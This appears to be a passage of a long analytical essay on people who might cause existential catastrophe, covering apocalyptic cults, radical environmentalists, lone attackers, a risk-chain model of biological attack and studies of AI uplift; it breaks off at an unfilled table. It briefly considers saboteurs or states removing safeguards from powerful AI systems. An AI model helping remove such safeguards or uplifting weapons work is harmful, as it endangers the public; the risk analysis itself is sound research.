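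The two men may disagree partly because they were describing different people. Lifton said that most ordinary members knew nothing about the weapons, so their accounts are good evidence of why people joined and stayed, but weaker evidence of what Asahara intended. According to Lifton, Asahara increasingly pressed the view that killing everyone in the defiled world would be an act of compassion, though not all of his followers believed it so starkly. Even on this reading, a purified people would inherit the Earth. Aum therefore provides strong evidence that a group can want a world war but little evidence that one can want human extinction.

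### Hastening the end and waiting for it

James Ellison's militia, The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord (CSA), had a simpler doctrine. Ellison believed that Christ would return only after a race war, which implied that starting the war would bring that return closer. The CSA began as a fairly conventional Christian fundamentalist community in the United States and became a terrorist group under Ellison.

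Torres, drawing on the religion scholar Frances Flannery, writes that the CSA trained 1,200 recruits at what it called its Endtime Overcomer Survival Training School. In the 1980s it also planned to bomb the federal building in Oklahoma City, but it never did, and in April 1985 it ended up in a standoff with the government. Ten years later Timothy McVeigh bombed the same building and killed 168 people. His bombing did not start a race war, so carrying out Ellison's plan would probably not have brought Ellison any nearer to his goal.

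Belief in an approaching end of the world is far more common than willingness to bring it about. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. That is equivalent to more than 90 million adults, almost none of whom have tried to bring about the end of the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish "activist" believers, who think they must cause the destruction themselves, from passive ones, who only prepare for it. Jehovah's Witnesses have kept apocalyptic ideas at the centre of their faith for generations, and the religion scholar Justin Meggitt cites them in *The study of terrorism and the problem of “apocalyptic”* as evidence that such ideas can be conservative. He also recalls a student who proudly told his class that the world would end in his lifetime, as the student's father and grandfather had believed about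 theirs.

Whether a prophecy leads believers to violence depends partly on the role it gives to human beings. Believers who think God alone sets the date of the end have nothing to gain by killing anyone, but if they think the end depends on a war that people can start, a few may try to start it. A group can also move from one position to the other while many of its prophecies stay much the same, as Aum did between 1987 and 1990.

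### Saving nature from people

Radical environmentalists have reached similar conclusions without a prophecy. The world's populations of wild vertebrates fell by an estimated 52 per cent between 1970 and 2010, and humans are responsible. Torres asks readers to imagine that a single species of cockroach was almost entirely to blame for that decline and for the start of a mass extinction. People would exterminate the cockroach, and someone who accepts biocentrism, the view that humans are worth no more than any other creature, might conclude that humanity should get the same treatment.

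The argument depends on readers not minding the death of cockroaches. A consistent biocentrist would mind and look for a gentler remedy in both cases. To justify extermination, one also has to believe that species or ecosystems matter more than the individuals in them, and that humans will keep doing damage however few remain.

The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front (GLF) describes humans as an alien species that cannot be trusted with the planet, so any survivors would leave the problem unsolved. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) recounts that the GLF urged a lone individual or small group to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases. In 1989, a contributor to *Earth First! Journal*, an American environmentalist magazine, had asked for research into a virus that would kill only humans.

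Neither appeal is known to have led to an attack, and the GLF may not have been entirely serious. Its 1994 statement is subtitled "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire suggesting that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. The statement is therefore weak evidence that an organised group ever set out to kill everyone, though a reader could still take it literally and act on it.

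The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would give his own life to press a button that killed millions. He was an influential writer, but he is not known to have attacked anyone. Even ten million deaths would reduce today's population by about 0.12 per cent, and births would replace that loss within two months.

Ted Kaczynski blamed the industrial system rather than humanity. Torres sums up Kaczynski's aim with the slogan "Back to the Pleistocene" and notes that he also advocated a "wilderness religion". His bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995, though he did not expect them to bring down civilisation. He was willing to kill for his doctrine, but working alone he could not produce the revolution it called for.

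Most people with similar beliefs are peaceful. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement agrees with the GLF that the Earth would be better off without humans, but it rejects violence and coercion. It asks people to stop having children, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". The two groups want the same outcome but disagree about whether anyone may force it on other people, so a researcher who asked only about their goals could not tell them apart.

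Other groups fall in between, such as the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. The FBI counted some of their affiliates among the most serious domestic terrorist threats in the United States, but neither group seeks human extinction.

### Ending suffering by ending life

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart criticised negative utilitarianism by imagining a "benevolent world-exploder", a ruler with a weapon that can kill everyone instantly and painlessly. If happiness counts for nothing, no amount of joy can make up for the suffering that every future life would contain, so the ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart rejected the theory because he thought this conclusion was obviously wrong.

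Someone could conclude that all sentient life involves so much suffering that it would be better for it to end. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found any non-state group or individual that had explicitly adopted this as a programme. Two years later, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. *Who shapes global risk* identifies the ideology behind the attack as "efilism" (from "life" spelt backwards), which holds this view.

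Bartkus used a conventional bomb against one building, and he was the only person it killed. The attack could not have ended life on Earth, but it shows that a philosophical objection to existence can help motivate real violence, which until then had been mostly a theoretical worry.

Smart's example also assumes a weapon that is painless and never fails, so using it causes no suffering. A real attempt would almost certainly cause a great deal, and if anyone survived and had children, suffering would continue. A negative utilitarian who weighed these risks carefully would therefore have strong reasons not to try. The same theory might even recommend protecting people from catastrophes that most of them would survive in misery. This is reassuring only to the extent that would-be attackers weigh the risks carefully, and Bartkus's bombing of a clinic suggests that some do not.

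Pro-extinctionism has a long and mostly non-violent history. Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process by which people die out, from "Being Extinct", the state afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, but most of them agree that a process full of pain and early death would be terrible. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks it would be better if humanity died out, but he rejects what he calls a "killing-extinction" and accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people choose not to have children.

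The nineteenth-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann is harder to classify. He thought existence was so full of suffering that humanity should end all life in the universe, a larger catastrophe than any of the terrorists wanted. But he admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this, and he urged people to keep developing science and civilisation until they found a way.

### Approval without violence

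Some people would be content for machines to replace humanity, and many of them would not call this extinction. Torres shows that whether it counts as extinction depends heavily on how "humanity" is defined. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a superintelligent machine. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also count our descendants as "human", even non-biological ones, if they matter morally at least as much as we do. If such a machine killed every member of our species and took our place, "humanity" would survive under these definitions.

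Torres acknowledges that people who define humanity broadly could still regard the deaths of more than eight billion people as a horrible catastrophe. Others might object to the killing but welcome a gradual replacement in which nobody died early. Torres argues that these people can sincerely agree that human extinction must be avoided while working to create a species that will supplant *Homo sapiens*.

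Approving of an existential catastrophe makes a person an agential risk only if they have access to a dangerous technology and the approval changes how they use it. A retired philosopher who hopes machines will succeed humanity has no effect on whether they do. An engineer with the same hope might put less effort into keeping an AI system under human control, or might not object when colleagues cut corners, even without intending to harm anyone.

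The same distinction applies to the other doctrines. VHEMT has no weapon and would not use one. A biologist who quietly agreed with the GLF would be much more worrying, though most people who find such arguments appealing never act on them. Torres, for example, is not a pro-extinctionist but admits to being "somewhat sympathetic" to the main arguments for the view. Finding those arguments persuasive does not by itself make someone a threat.

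Approval could also have an indirect effect, if a peaceful writer persuades someone less peaceful that the world would be better empty. But much of philosophy could inspire a violent person, and a peaceful movement may equally give people with bleak views a harmless way to act on them. Meggitt mentions the suggestion that apocalyptic religion may work this way, protecting against terrorism rather than leading to it.

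### What apocalyptic talk reveals

Meggitt thinks researchers should stop describing any terrorism as "apocalyptic", partly because they use the word to mean different things. Some use it for any attack that threatens catastrophe, others for attackers who want to bring about a new world, and others for ideas descended from ancient religious texts. An attack can fit one description without fitting the rest, so evidence that a group quotes the Book of Revelation may be taken to show that it wants to destroy the world.

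The case of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in 2011, shows how a religious text's influence on an attacker can be overstated. Flannery used a quotation from Revelation in Breivik's manifesto to argue that the biblical book still inspires hatred of Muslims. Meggitt found no other quotation from Revelation in the manifesto's 1,518 pages, which also quote Tennyson's poems once.

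Members of apocalyptic groups may also be less controlled by their beliefs than analysts tend to assume. Meggitt argues that they may hold these beliefs loosely or only from time to time, and that groups are often most violent when belief is weakening and people are starting to leave. One case that Torres includes among the dangers of apocalyptic religion fits this pattern. In 2000 a Ugandan sect, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, killed 778 people after a prophecy had failed and its members had become restless. Aum's first murder of a member also came after that member decided to leave. In both cases the leaders seem to have killed partly to keep control of a group they were losing, a motive that doctrine alone would not have revealed.

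Gregg (2014), in *Defining and Distinguishing Secular and Religious Terrorism*, treats bringing on the apocalypse as one of three goals of religious terrorism. But she says that a disproportionate focus on this goal has made all religious terrorism look irrational and unrestrained.

Meggitt's strongest points concern what people can infer from language. He is less convincing when he points out that none of the deadliest attacks of recent decades threatened humanity's existence, because people who worry about much more powerful future weapons can agree. In his longer treatment, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* (2020), he reaches a milder conclusion. He finds good grounds for abandoning the term but recommends a narrower definition, since people are unlikely to stop using it.

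A narrower category could include only people who believe they must cause the catastrophe themselves and have taken practical steps towards it. Most of the cases here would not qualify. Linkola and the GLF published their views but are not known to have gone further. Kaczynski and Bartkus were violent, but on too small a scale to achieve the larger aim. The CSA planned attacks but never came close to a war. Aum clearly qualifies if Lifton is right about the November plan, and it is the only one of these actors that spent years developing weapons capable of mass killing.

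One clear case in several decades is too few to estimate how often such groups arise, but it shows that they can, and that an organisation of educated people can persuade itself to commit mass murder within a few years. The case also suggests that Aum's decision that killing helped the victim, its abandonment of everyone outside the group, and its laboratories were better warning signs than its prophecies.

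### Private grievances

Some attackers have no doctrine that anyone else would recognise. Torres calls them idiosyncratic actors and considers them especially worrying because they may be the most numerous type of potential attacker. The main examples are Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999, and Marvin Heemeyer.

Harris and Klebold had hoped to match the Oklahoma City bombing, but their largest bombs did not explode. Nearly 500 people were in the school cafeteria and could have died. Torres emphasizes that the two boys were willing both to kill indiscriminately and to die. If people like them had more powerful weapons, they might kill far more people for much the same reasons.

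Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado, had been in a zoning dispute with his town for years and owed several thousand dollars in fines. In June 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through the town for more than two hours, destroying buildings, and then killed himself. Nobody else died, and some sympathetic residents said he had taken care not to hurt anyone. Torres adds that the absence of other deaths may have been partly luck, since Heemeyer also shot at propane tanks.

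Torres's hypothetical attacker resembles Heemeyer but hates civilisation as a whole, which is much broader than hating a town. Heemeyer quarrelled with particular people over a business and attacked buildings in the town where this happened. More powerful weapons would have let him do more damage there, but they would not have given him a reason to attack anywhere else. The Columbine attack is the better example because it was less selective, though it too took place at the killers' own school.

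Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest three ways a personal motive might lead someone to try to destroy humanity. Severe depression or trauma could turn into hatred of everybody and lead to murder-suicide on a huge scale. A person with a serious mental illness might have delusions in which a voice orders them to end the world. Someone else might construct a belief system that seems irrational to outsiders but leads logically to Armageddon. Kallenborn and Ackerman do not name anyone who has acted for any of these reasons.

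Private motives are hard to foresee because the signs that precede an attack are usually common among people who never attack anyone. Torres cites a finding that about two-thirds of premeditated school shootings had some connection with bullying, but almost none of the vast number of children who are bullied shoot anybody. A zoning dispute predicts an attack even less reliably than bullying does.

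Torres hopes that advances in psychology, or machines that read people's brains, might one day identify people likely to be violent. Suppose such a test caught 90 per cent of future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else. In a country of 50 million people that contained 50 future attackers, it would flag 45 of them, along with about 500,000 harmless people. Only about one flagged person in 11,000 would be a threat. The test would be useless, and probably oppressive, for searching a whole population, but it might still help to screen the staff of a few laboratories, where a false alarm could lead to a conversation or a second interview.

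Motives can be unclear even after an attack. Torres thinks the deeper motive at Columbine was revenge on bullies, whereas Langman emphasises the ideology of Eric Harris, one of the two attackers. They disagree even though both had access to what Harris did and said. Identifying the motive in advance would have been at least as hard, because there was less evidence.

The privacy of these motives also makes it hard to recruit anyone. Other people had nothing to gain from Heemeyer's grievance, though some may have sympathised. Harris did have a partner, but the two were already friends at the same school, and recruiting a team of specialists would be much harder. An attacker who works alone and tells nobody cannot be betrayed, but has to do everything without help.

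The line between private and ideological motives is blurry. Heemeyer said God had asked him to carry out his attack, but no religious movement shared his revelation, whereas Bartkus held a doctrine that other people shared. *Who shapes global risk* observes that lone attackers may belong to loose online communities and often assemble their beliefs from several ideologies. Such communities could weaken the protection that attackers' isolation gives everyone else. If despairing people find each other online and agree on a theory of why the world should end, their private wish becomes a doctrine that can attract helpers.

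### A forecast from 2016

In 2016 Torres predicted that environmental decline would increase the danger from ecoterrorists, apocalyptic groups and idiosyncratic actors over the coming decades. Droughts, food shortages and mass migration would make people more desperate and lead them to treat each other worse, which would create more grievances. Visible damage to nature would push some activists towards violence. Floods, famines and disease would also seem to confirm old prophecies about the end of the world.

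The argument about religion relies on Juergensmeyer, who thinks people are more likely to see a crisis as a cosmic struggle if it threatens their identity and dignity, if losing would be unthinkable, and if no ordinary human action can solve it. Torres expected climate change to produce these conditions widely. New technologies could add to the disruption, and as Juergensmeyer put it, "radical change breeds radical religion".

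The main example is Syria. A study that Torres cites linked climate change to the record drought of 2007 to 2010, and the drought to the civil war that began in 2011. The Islamic State then grew powerful during the war. Torres calls this a "straight line of causation", which is too strong, though each link may be partly right. The Islamic State's forerunner was fighting in Iraq before the drought began, and the drought did not produce its doctrine. At most, the drought helped an existing group gain territory and recruits.

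Torres also argues that if a fixed share of believers are extremists, the number of extremists will rise as the number of Christians and Muslims grows. On that assumption, though, the number of extremists grows only as fast as the number of believers. Torres notes that there would also be more people to oppose them.

The results so far do not favour the forecast, although ten years is a short test of a prediction about decades. Worldwide deaths from terrorism fell by more than half between 2014 and 2019 while the climate continued to warm, which counts against any simple link between environmental decline and terrorism. This is weaker evidence about Torres's specific claim, because the total includes every kind of group and depends heavily on a few wars. Violence by a small apocalyptic sect or a lone environmentalist could have doubled without visibly changing the total.

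More specific evidence comes from later surveys of people who might want to destroy the world, which include no new environmental examples. The environmentalists Kallenborn and Ackerman discussed in 2023 had all become known before 2016, as had the GLF, the example used in *Who shapes global risk* in 2026. The one new attack in that essay, the Palm Springs bombing, was motivated by a wish to end suffering and had no clear connection with the environment. These surveys chose illustrations and did not try to count every case, so they cannot rule out an increase. But if environmental decline had already produced a wave of people who wanted to end humanity or civilisation, one would expect the surveys to include at least one new environmental example.

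The mechanism remains plausible. *Who shapes global risk* cites British election research by Stevens and Banducci suggesting that extreme views may grow alongside feelings of threat, including threats to people's own security. However, many more people hold extreme views than kill for them, and people who feel threatened by climate change can respond in many ways, from joining a political party to deciding not to have children. A proper test would count attacks by motive over several decades and compare places that suffered severe environmental damage with similar places that did not.

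Torres also named dates to watch. Expectations that the world will end have risen before at the turn of an Islamic century. The year 1400 in the Islamic calendar began in 1979, when insurgents seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca and claimed that the Mahdi, Islam's end-times saviour, was among them. The year 1500 will begin in 2076. Before that, by Torres's reckoning, 2039 will mark 1,200 years since the Mahdi of the main branch of Shia Islam went into hiding.

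## Which actors could do it, and by what route

Aum Shinrikyo had scientists, secret laboratories and several years to work, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. An attacker has to complete a series of difficult tasks, and failure at any one usually ends the attempt. Governments and large organisations are better at such tasks than individuals, but there are far more individuals. Which group poses the greater danger depends largely on how many tasks there are and how hard each one is.

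### A chain of steps

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) presents a simple model of which actors could carry out a biological attack, such as "biohackers" (people who do biology outside professional laboratories), disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. In the model, an actor who intends harm must succeed at *N* separate steps before releasing anything harmful. Actors with more power, meaning greater resources and abilities, have a better chance of succeeding at every step.

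An actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero for very weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out near certainty for very strong ones. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are extremely common and each higher level of power is much rarer than the one below. If the steps are independent and an actor passes each with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *N* steps is *p*^*N*.

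Suppose a tenfold increase in power makes actors a hundred times rarer but ten times more likely to succeed at each step. If there is only one step, the stronger actors as a group will succeed a tenth as often as the weaker ones. With two steps the totals are equal, and with three the stronger actors succeed ten times as often. This advantage fades among the most powerful actors, who already pass almost every step and gain little from extra power. The most likely perpetrator is therefore powerful, but need not be the most powerful actor.

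A cruder example, also with invented numbers, has only two kinds of actor. A million weak actors each pass a step with probability 0.1, and ten strong ones each pass it with probability 0.9. Each actor tries once.

| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors | Strong actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 | 37% |
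| 4 | 100 | 6.6 | 6% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 | 0.7% |

Removing a step makes the weak actors ten times as likely to succeed but the strong ones only about 1.1 times as likely, so the weak actors become the more likely source when the number of steps falls from six to five. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern for its full model. If a biological event happens, the perpetrator is probably highly powered, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors "can quickly overtake" the powerful ones as the likely source.

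These results concern who is responsible if an attack succeeds, not how likely an attack is. In the example, cutting the number of steps from six to three adds only two expected successes by strong actors but raises the total from about 6 to about 1,000.

The example also assumes that weak and strong actors are equally willing to try. At six steps the strong actors lead by 5.3 to 1, so they would lose that lead if they were less than about a fifth as willing. Powerful actors usually have more to lose, and the largest past weapons programmes do not seem to have aimed at extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to develop or use a biological weapon that would pose an existential risk. It warns that deterrence could give states a reason to try if politics became more unstable or the Biological Weapons Convention,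 which bans such weapons, broke down.

A "biological event" can also be small. More steps have to succeed to threaten humanity than to kill a few people, so a weak actor might be the most likely source of a small attack even if only a powerful one had any real chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

### Insiders and repeated attempts

Raising the probability of passing one step to the power of *N* gives the probability of passing all *N* steps only if the steps are independent. Suppose a tenth of weak actors can pass every step and the rest can pass none. The average chance of passing a step is then one in ten, but 100,000 of the million would succeed however long the chain was.

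That is an extreme case, but even a small group of unusually capable people would matter. If 100 of the million weak actors had the skills and access to pass each of six steps with probability 0.9, about 53 of them would be expected to succeed, ten times as many as among the ten strong actors. Sandberg and Nelson's model can include such people if "power" covers everything that helps at any step. Someone who has no money or organisation but already works in the right place is harder to fit into the model.

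Audrey Kurth Cronin argues in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2022) that the most significant new risks of biological attack come largely from knowledgeable scientists "with questionable motives", proxies backed by hostile states, and people who experiment irresponsibly with new biotechnology. A scientist with legitimate access may have already completed several of the steps toward an attack, while a proxy can use a government's resources without sharing all of its reasons for restraint. Irresponsible experimenters don't intend to attack anyone, so a chain of steps that begins with intent doesn't include them.

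Weak actors would also succeed much more often if they could repeat a failed step. With ten independent tries at each of six steps, about 76,000 of the million weak actors would complete all six. Real attackers are unlikely to get that many tries, because each one takes time and money and may lead to arrest. Repeated tries are also often not independent, since a person who fails because of a misunderstanding will tend to fail again for the same reason.

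### The hardest step

The example also makes every step equally hard, which is unrealistic. Sandberg and Nelson found that if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose weak actors have a 0.9 probability of passing each of five steps but only a one in ten million chance of passing the sixth. A million of them could expect about 0.06 successes between them. A technology that made the five easy steps certain would raise this only to 0.1, whereas one that made actors ten times more likely to pass the hard step would raise it to 0.6.

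Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biological attacks on a global scale do have one such step, which is finding out how a newly designed organism would spread outside the laboratory. He reasons that the spread depends mostly on the surroundings and very little on the organism's design, so nobody can predict it from the design alone. Developers would have to test the organism, learn from the result and test again after every change. He estimates that this is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier steps.

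If Montague is right, only a deliberate and well-funded developer could produce a new organism capable of global catastrophe. Lone attackers and very small groups could not afford the work. Accidental development would be extremely unlikely, because the work takes many rounds of deliberate redesign. Montague treats the escape of an existing natural pathogen as a separate problem of laboratory safety, so his argument does not address Torres's worry about leaks. States could afford the work, but he thinks they broadly avoid biological weapons because there are easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations large enough to pay for the work, small enough to escape notice and malevolent enough to want the result, and he gives Aum as one of two examples.

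Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that weak actors as a class represent "the bulk of the danger". In their abstract, they conclude nearly the opposite, that the likely perpetrator is powerful unless the chain of steps is short. Montague's summary fits their warning about what happens as steps disappear, but not their main result. Their finding about unequal steps also tends to support his view, since a single enormous obstacle would favour powerful actors. The two papers disagree mainly about how difficult the real steps are, which an abstract model cannot determine.

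Montague cannot settle it with data either, because, as he acknowledges at the start, there is none. His estimate of the difficulty spans a factor of 1,000, which matters a great deal when there are many actors. If a million weak actors each had a one in 10,000 chance of passing the hard step, about 100 would pass it, but if the chance were one in 10 million, the expected number would be 0.1. He argues that an organism released without testing would probably fail to spread or turn out not to be very new. This is reasonable, but how reassuring it is depends on how likely those outcomes are and how many people try.

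The argument also covers only new organisms. Montague accepts that known diseases can be dangerous, but thinks they are much less so because doctors and officials already know how to recognise and fight them.

### Is the chain getting shorter?

A technology can help weak actors by removing a step or by making one easier. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "deskilling" for a fall in the education, skill and experience that a task requires. They think deskilling matters more to the terrorist threat than the power of new techniques. As evidence, they describe an international competition in which hundreds of teams of school and university students design biological systems. The winning entries reach a level that, until recently, only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could achieve.

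Student teams have teachers, legal supplies and no need for secrecy, so their success reveals little about what a terrorist could do. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) called it a "myth" that the growth of amateur biology could offer bioterrorists useful knowledge, tools and equipment. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote other specialists who think the probability of encountering an engineered threat is "approaching certainty". A 2018 report by the American National Academies took a position between these views, describing serious bottlenecks but acknowledging that most, if not all, of them could be overcome in time.

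The forum post *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii* argues that weak actors account for most of the risk. It calls past bioterrorism "extremely rare and fortunately wimpy" and attributes this mostly to technological limits. It argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and that AI might provide those means.

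The historical record cannot confirm that attacks are rare because many people want to carry them out but cannot. Attacks would be equally rare if hardly anyone wanted to. Most people who have advocated human extinction never attempted any attack, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole reason. But some people may never have tried because they knew they would fail, and they might reconsider if the task became easy.

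### Whom AI would help

AI could explain unfamiliar science, find mistakes or do part of the work. How much this helps an attacker depends on how many steps it affects. In the six-step example, doubling the weak actors' chance at every step would raise their expected successes from 1 to 64, but doubling it at only one step would raise them to 2. The strong actors already pass each step 90 per cent of the time, so even perfect help would raise their expected successes only from 5.3 to 10.

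An AI system that answers difficult questions about biology may therefore add little to the danger if the real obstacles are practical skill, materials or access to a laboratory. To find out, researchers need to watch people attempt practical work. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in biology. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

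The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but only four people finished in one group and five in the other, so the result is compatible with AI having doubled their chance of success or halved it. Hong and colleagues tested only models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for the more capable models released since. The novices also did not have to hide what they were doing or obtain their own equipment, as attackers would.

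In June 2026, Anthropic made a more worrying assessment, but about different actors. In the system card (a published report on a model's abilities and safety) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its judgement is not directly comparable with a trial of novices using older models.

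The trial's results and Anthropic's statement could both be right. On an S-shaped curve, the same amount of help makes the most difference to actors in the steep middle part. Those at the bottom gain little because they lack too many other things, and those at the top would have succeeded anyway. An actor's position depends on the task: a trained team might be near the top for routine laboratory work but in the middle for something nobody has done before, while a novice might be at the bottom for both. If that is the present situation, AI is making a small number of capable actors more capable but has not yet made large numbers of weak ones dangerous. Better models could move novices up the curve.

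Montague doubts that AI will remove the step he considers hardest. He argues that this step depends on information nobody has collected from the outside world, so more intelligence would not help, just as mathematical ability cannot solve an equation with two unknowns without another fact. This seems right for an exact prediction, but an attacker may need only a rough one, and AI might reduce the number of tests needed to get it.

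### The focus on lone attackers

Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, the co-author of the risk-chain paper, welcome the attention that AI companies pay to pandemics. But they say the field is too focused on "a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model", which leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". almauroni quotes their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

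If the risk chain is long, it supports their complaint, because a group or a state would be more likely than an individual to succeed. The reason to focus on individuals is that, if AI removes enough steps, the risk from them would grow fastest, and a company that waited for the first attack would act too late. But research on novices cannot show how much the same system would help a funded team of specialists, and Anthropic's statement suggests that the amount of help may be very different.

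### Using someone else's weapons

The risk chain describes attackers who do everything themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider routes where most of the destructive force comes from something else, such as a state's arsenal, an approaching asteroid or a government's reaction to an attack. An actor too weak to get through many of the chain's steps might still be dangerous by one of these routes.

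Kallenborn and Ackerman begin with the direct attack, in which terrorists use a weapon of their own. Among existing technologies, they think only biotechnology could plausibly give a small group a weapon that threatened humanity, because living things reproduce and a small release could in principle spread without limit. But natural barriers and human countermeasures make it very hard for any disease to kill everyone, and they expect that overcoming these obstacles would take extraordinary scientific and practical ability.

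They also discuss two technologies that do not yet exist: a superintelligent AI controlled by terrorists, and microscopic self-replicating machines. The engineer Eric Drexler calculated that if one such machine copied itself without interruption, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. His calculation assumes that the machines never run out of material, and real ones would also need energy and a way to spread. Some scientists doubt that anyone could build them.

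Kallenborn and Ackerman put the current risk from uninvented technologies at zero. They expect the risk to jump once someone invents such a technology, then rise as knowledge of it spreads, while governments try to reduce it with controls. Safety standards would do little to stop terrorists, who could ignore them. A need for rare equipment would be a better barrier, though not against insiders. For example, if superintelligence required an enormous data centre, a terrorist group could not build one, but a radicalised employee might already work at one.

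In an indirect attack, an actor tries to make someone else do the damage. A terrorist group that obtained a nuclear weapon would have far too few to threaten humanity, so it would have to cause a large war between nuclear-armed states. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two kinds of methods for doing this. Technical methods exploit the systems that control nuclear weapons or warn of an attack, while political methods mislead a country's leaders about what a rival has done. They think allowing AI to launch weapons autonomously would probably make such deception easier, because AI systems can fail badly in situations they were not built for.

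The political route works only if leaders react as the attackers hope, often several times in a row. If four decisions each had an even chance of going the attackers' way (an invented figure), the plan would work one time in sixteen. It would also need a severe crisis between nuclear powers, which terrorists cannot count on. Such a crisis would be dangerous even without terrorists, so it may be hard to say how much of the risk is agential.

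A planetary defence system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could, in principle, push one towards it. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider this extremely difficult and think it would probably require a sympathiser inside the organisation that ran the mission. Such an attack would become more plausible if private companies learned to move asteroids for mining.

### Spoiler attacks

A spoiler attack sabotages a measure that would have prevented a catastrophe. Someone who disables a mission to deflect an approaching asteroid may cause human extinction without directly hurting anybody. Kallenborn and Ackerman's other examples include disrupting peace talks between nuclear powers, sabotaging a project to cool the climate, and removing the safeguards on a superintelligent AI system.

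Some of these would require technical knowledge, but they think the necessary abilities would generally not be unusual for a terrorist organisation, or even a lone attacker. The saboteur also need not want a catastrophe. Environmentalists might attack a climate-cooling project because they believe it will damage nature, and nationalists might wreck a peace agreement because they dislike its terms. But ordinary political movements have no reason to want an asteroid to hit the Earth, so anyone who sabotaged its deflection would probably be hoping for the end of the world. The doomsday-button test would identify this saboteur but miss the environmentalists and nationalists.

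Timing is the main difficulty. World leaders have decades in which to reschedule a climate summit. In 2022, astronomers found 2022 AP7, an asteroid 1.1 to 2.3 kilometres across, but they do not expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries. Sabotaging a deflection mission might therefore have no effect today but be disastrous in 2300. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe this asteroid as large enough to destroy humanity, but elsewhere in their paper they make the much weaker claim that an asteroid one to two kilometres across would kill a substantial fraction of the world's population.

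The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their argument, imagines an asteroid 20 kilometres across, detected three months before impact. The leader of a spiritual group decides that a higher power has sent it and, the day before it arrives, damages the launch site so badly that repairs would take at least three weeks. The story shows how a short delay could be fatal. But with only three months' warning, a real mission might well fail even without sabotage, because it would have to reach the asteroid long before impact to change its course enough. Years of warning would allow more time to repair the damage or launch a replacement.

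Most spoilers can also do only limited harm, because disabling a protective measure normally cannot make a hazard more dangerous than it would have been with no protection. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, so the chance of an impact in a given century is about 1 in 60,000. Even if saboteurs always succeeded, they could not raise the risk from these asteroids above that level. The limit is much higher for nuclear war or advanced AI, where the danger without safeguards could be far greater. It also rises if people take larger risks because they trust a safeguard, for example by running an AI system that they would otherwise have switched off.

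### Harm through the reaction

In the last of Kallenborn and Ackerman's pathways, "systemic harm", attackers carry out an ordinary attack, perhaps a very large one, and the world responds in a way that leaves it more vulnerable to an existential catastrophe from another cause. The attackers neither want such a catastrophe nor try to stop anyone from preventing one.

After a biological attack, frightened governments might restrict research so severely that scientists were unprepared for the next natural pandemic. A government might also devote so much money and attention to terrorism that it neglected other dangers. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's scenario, terrorists destroy Manhattan with a nuclear weapon. The United States then cuts funding for almost everything unrelated to rebuilding and revenge, including planetary defence, and a few years later astronomers discover an approaching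 asteroid. The response might also be dangerous in itself, for example if a state hurriedly removed the safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt down a terrorist group.

Overreaction matters more if permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman treat this possibility separately because researchers disagree about it. After an attack, governments might introduce constant surveillance out of concern for security, and later rulers might use it to make their power permanent. Or a would-be dictator might exploit the attack at once, as the Nazis exploited the fire at the German parliament in 1933.

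An attack that contributes to a catastrophe by provoking an overreaction is only partly an agential risk, because the outcome also depends on the choices of governments, voters and officials, who react in fairly predictable ways. Studying the group responsible could help prevent the attack, but studying how states behave after a shock would be more useful for preventing the overreaction.

### How likely any of this is

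Kallenborn and Ackerman compare the routes by how strongly an attacker must want existential harm, how capable the attacker must be, and how much success depends on circumstances outside the attacker's control. They call the comparison preliminary. The table gives their assessments in words.

| Route | Wish for existential harm | Capability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
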